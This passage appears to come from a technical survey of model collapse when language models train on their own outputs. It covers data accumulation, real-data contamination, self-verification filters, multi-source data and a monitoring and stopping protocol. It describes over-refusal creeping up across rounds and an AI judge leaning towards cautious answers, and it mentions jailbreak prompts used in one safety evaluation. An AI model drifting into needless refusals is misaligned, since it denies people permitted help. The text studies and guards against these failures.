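| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of $v$. After 100 batches, the original data makes up only 1% of the accumulated set, but the early generated batches are still close to it and keep the estimate from drifting.

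To test this on language models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, starting from new weights each round. Error on held-out stories rose when they replaced the earlier data with synthetic stories, and stayed level or fell when they added the synthetic stories to it. A growing dataset of purely synthetic stories still made the models worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. With a model that generates images of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

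Accumulating data does much less to limit a consistent bias. Suppose a judge's choices shift the average of every generated batch by $d$. The accumulated estimate moves by $d/i$ at batch $i$, which adds up to $1.9d$ after ten batches and $4.2d$ after 100. Replacing the data would give $9d$ and $99d$, so accumulation makes the error grow far more slowly but never stops it from growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that a large bias in a model's estimates makes collapse happen sooner. In *Alignment Tampering*, the share of biased responses approached 100% even though the reward model was trained on all the preference pairs collected so far.

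### Adding new real data

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop that also receives new real data. In every round, a share $\alpha$ of the added examples is real, the latest model generates the rest, and all earlier data stays in the training set. They call this contaminated recursive training. If the error of a model trained on $n$ clean examples would shrink like $n^{-p}$, they prove that the error after $t$ rounds shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

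$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

The averaging example shows where $\alpha$ comes from. In round $t$, the new real data differs from the true value by zero on average, while the generated data carries over the previous estimate's error. On average, the combined error is therefore the previous error multiplied by $1-\alpha/t$. Over many rounds, the product of these factors is roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$.

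The guaranteed decrease in error can be very slow. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds when half of the new data is real, and about a thousand times as many when 10% is. New real data also stops a consistent bias from growing without limit, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound. If a judge shifts each generated batch by $d$, the bias in the averaging example settles at $d$ when half of the new data is real and at $9d$ when 10% is.

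Small amounts of real data worked better than these rates suggest in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model for 50 rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights and using Wikipedia as the source of real text. When they trained the model only on generated text, its output lost nearly all its variety and its predictions of real text got steadily worse. When 10% of the text in each round was real, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving.

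The proof does not directly cover loops where a judge or reward model selects the data, or training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also treats the real data as ground truth. If that data has a fixed bias, the model converges to the biased distribution at the same rate. A developer who keeps adding human labels that favour long answers will therefore get a model with a stable preference for long answers. If the developer gradually corrects the labels, the speed of that correction also limits the convergence rate, along with $p$ and $\alpha$.

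### How much synthetic data is too much?

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, looked for a practical limit. They fine-tuned Pythia models, a family that differs mainly in size, on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data. Each model had written its own synthetic examples, and the researchers did not filter them. These are the scores of the 6.9-billion-parameter model after one round:

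| Synthetic share | Mathematics | Code | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.1 | 18.9 | 68.2 |
| 10% | 23.7 | 18.3 | 67.8 |
| 20% | 22.8 | 17.6 | 67.3 |
| 30% | 19.3 | 14.7 | 65.1 |
| 50% | 14.2 | 10.4 | 60.3 |

Du and colleagues call synthetic data shares of up to 20% safe, with performance within 3% of the starting level. But with the 20% mixture, scores were already 5% below the original in mathematics and 7% below in code. The losses grew faster beyond that point. Larger models lost less. With 30% synthetic data, the 410-million-parameter model lost 38% of its mathematics score and the 12-billion-parameter model lost 16%.

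A 20% limit would rule out most of the methods in this field, including some that work. ThinkSafe trained Qwen3-4B entirely on the model's own responses, and its reasoning scores rose. Filtering probably explains part of the difference, since wrong solutions went into the Pythia training data unfiltered. Raising the synthetic share also left fewer real examples in the mixture, which may account for some of the loss. Du and colleagues ran at most three rounds and did not test safety or refusals, so their threshold is weak evidence about either.

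### Checking outputs before training

A model can check its own outputs to remove errors that would otherwise enter the next round. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering outputs by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse even when all the data is synthetic. With neither such a filter nor enough real data, the theory predicts that error grows exponentially.

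Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. Suppose a check accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $a(x,y)$. The accepted responses then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p$ is the model and $Z(x)$ is the share of its responses that the check accepts. If the check accepts everything the model is likely to write with the same probability, $a$ and $Z$ cancel and $q = p$. The loop then behaves as if it had no check at all, even if the check still discards most of the data.

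Song and colleagues tested this on four models that write code. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a check selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. The external checks tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. One self-check kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model. The other kept the quarter for which the model most favoured the word "good" over "bad". The table shows the share of programming problems each model solved after five rounds with its best external check and its best self-check, chosen by HumanEval+ score.

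| Model | Test | Original | No check | External check | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| SantaCoder | MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2-3B | HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
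| Code Llama-7B | HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| Code Llama-7B | MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 17.5% |

Every version ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but these results don't establish that. A self-check did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no check. The external checks were also weak, because a program can compile and still give wrong answers. Running each program and comparing its output with the right answer would be a fairer example of external verification.

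Many of the differences between versions may be noise. When the researchers reversed 5% of the compile check's decisions, the model kept only 4% of its original HumanEval score, compared with 23% under the unaltered check. With 20% of decisions reversed, it kept 26%, so the damage did not increase with the number of errors. Much of the loss came in the first round, before any feedback between rounds. None of the versions trained on human-written code, so some of the decline could come from the fine-tuning recipe.

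The predictability check most resembles the confidence filter that Fu and colleagues analysed. Compared with no check, it gave a higher final score in three of the eight combinations of model and test, a lower score in four and the same score in one.

The two results differ in whether the model's score still distinguishes good outputs from bad ones as the model changes. If better answers consistently receive higher confidence, a filter based on confidence removes errors. If the model becomes equally confident in everything it writes, the filter stops helping, and if it becomes confident in its mistakes, the filter starts selecting them. The definition of success also matters. Song and colleagues measured whether programs worked, while success in the self-rewarding theory of Fu and colleagues requires only that the model be confident.

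Song and colleagues also derive a condition under which AI review is safe. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the reviewer's probability of accepting an output and that of a trusted external standard. Let $z_0$ be the smallest share of outputs that the standard accepts for any prompt. If $\varepsilon$ is below $z_0$, the total difference between the two sets of accepted probabilities is at most

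$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the limit is 0.22 on a scale that runs to 2. If the standard accepts only a tenth of the outputs, the limit rises to 2, the top of the scale, and so provides no guarantee. A small reviewing error therefore matters most on prompts where the model rarely gives an acceptable answer, and these are often the prompts where safety training is needed.

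SIGMA's self-checks may have worked better because they tested each task against specific written requirements, although that experiment generated data only once. Outside checkers can also help, even if they are imperfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) found that imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in news summarisation and a matrix calculation.

But a fixed verifier also limits what the model can learn. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026) shows for linear regression that filtering can improve a model at first, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge, which may differ from the truth. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that a verifier with access to only a small, unrepresentative part of the real data makes biased selections. For example, a safety classifier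 trained on few medical questions could remove good medical answers in every round.

### Using data from several models

When a model trains only on its own text, every example carries its own habits. Mixing in text from other models dilutes those habits. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with supervised fine-tuning of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The training data consisted of answers to general questions from a public collection. Each dataset had three versions, with answers written by a single Llama model, by four models of similar size, or by people.

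For the 8B model, the single source was the model itself, so that comparison is between self-made data and a mixture. Its self-preference score measures how much more it favours its own news summaries than those of other writers, with zero meaning no preference.

| Training data for the 8B model | Perplexity of its answers to the original model | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.30 | 0.258 |
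| Its own answers | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Training on its own answers made the model's output slightly more predictable, while training on the mixture made it slightly less predictable. The model trained on the mixture also predicted human text better than the one trained on its own answers. The self-preference figures are harder to interpret. After training on human answers, the 8B judge chose each writer's summaries almost exactly half the time, as a judge picking at random would. Its bias may have disappeared because it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones.

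Variety in the source models helped or hurt safety depending on the models' size. Schaffelder and Gatt combined harmful questions with jailbreak prompts and counted answers that were both harmful and well written. With small source models, using a single source was especially risky. With multi-source data, the 70B model gave dangerous answers more often as the source models grew larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models have conflicting safety behaviors, which make the trained model's policy less consistent. They did not test this explanation, and they relied on a Llama model to grade all the answers. The experiment also covered only one round, so it can't show whether variety slows the build-up of errors.

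Mixed sources can help in SFT and still do harm in preference pairs, as the attack rates in *More is Less* suggest, because the two methods learn from different quantities. SFT moves the model towards the average of all the responses, so the habits of several sources partly cancel out. DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Suppose two sources differ by $\Delta$ in some feature of style, such as the use of lists, and answers from the first source win a share $w$ of the pairs that contrast them. The average difference in style between winner and loser is then

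$$w\Delta - (1-w)\Delta = (2w-1)\,\Delta$$

If one source always wins, every pair trains the model on the full difference in style between the sources. This effect averages out if each source wins half the time. It also disappears if both answers in a pair come from the same source, because $\Delta$ is then zero on average. Developers who want variety in DPO data could therefore use different models for different prompts but take both answers to each prompt from the same model. Which model wrote an answer would then no longer predict whether it was preferred, though the two answers could still differ in style in other ways.

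### Monitoring the loop and stopping it

All these safeguards can fail without obvious signs, so developers need measurements that the loop cannot influence. Before the first round, they should set aside harmful and harmless prompts and never use them to generate, filter or tune anything. The harmless prompts should include ordinary requests, look-alikes and boundary pairs, because over-refusal can rise on one kind while it falls on another. Developers should also keep a second set unused until they have chosen a final version, so that they can score that version without bias.

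In every round, people should label a random sample of the latest outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The direction of the judge's errors should be checked as well as its agreement rate, because the direction determines whether the errors accumulate. Suppose people and the judge disagree on 40 of 200 pairs that each contain a helpful and a cautious answer. If the errors were random and the two kinds of answer won equally often, the judge would choose the cautious answer in about 20 of those 40 pairs, give or take six. If it does so in 30, it almost certainly leans towards caution. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, so labelling 200 pairs would cost a few hundred dollars per round.

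The judge should also label the same fixed set of older pairs every round. If its verdicts change, the judge has drifted. If they stay the same but it agrees less with people on new outputs, the new outputs are of a kind it could never judge reliably. A rising acceptance rate also needs investigating, since it can mean that the outputs have improved or that the check no longer rejects bad ones.

Du and colleagues propose using calibration as an early warning. They report that with 30% synthetic data, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.14 in the first round, while accuracy in mathematics fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. But in their main results they report 19.3% for what appears to be the same model, task, mixture and round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell substantially in the same round as the gap grew, so there was no advance warning.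 Calibration is easy to track, but it shouldn't replace the human labels.

Developers should compare each round's model with the original model as well as with the previous round's. Suppose over-refusal starts at 5% and rises by 1.5 points per round. In a test of 500 harmless prompts, one round's rise is about one standard error, so it looks like chance. After six rounds, over-refusal has risen nine points, which is nearly five standard errors. Developers should decide in advance how far unsafe responses and over-refusal may rise above the original model's rates, and stop if any round exceeds either limit.

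Fixed tests can miss habits that nobody thought to measure, as happened with the goblins. Developers could find some of these habits by comparing how often each word and phrase appears in the new training data and in the original model's answers to the same prompts. With 10,000 responses in each set, an increase from 0.2% to 0.5% of responses is about 3.6 standard errors. A search through thousands of words will turn up some increases of that size by chance, so developers should check whether an increase persists in new samples.

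Finally, developers have to decide when to stop. They can train several copies in each round with different random seeds and count a gain in the average score only if it exceeds two standard errors of the difference between rounds. With three copies per round and a standard deviation of one point between runs, that threshold is 1.6 points. A smaller gain may be real, but the round may also have done small harms that the tests cannot yet detect, and consistent biases can keep growing after the useful gains have ended. It is therefore safer to stop and keep the earlier version when a round falls short of the threshold.

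If a round exceeds a safety limit, the developers should discard its data as well as its weights, because restarting training would not by itself remove a fault in the data.
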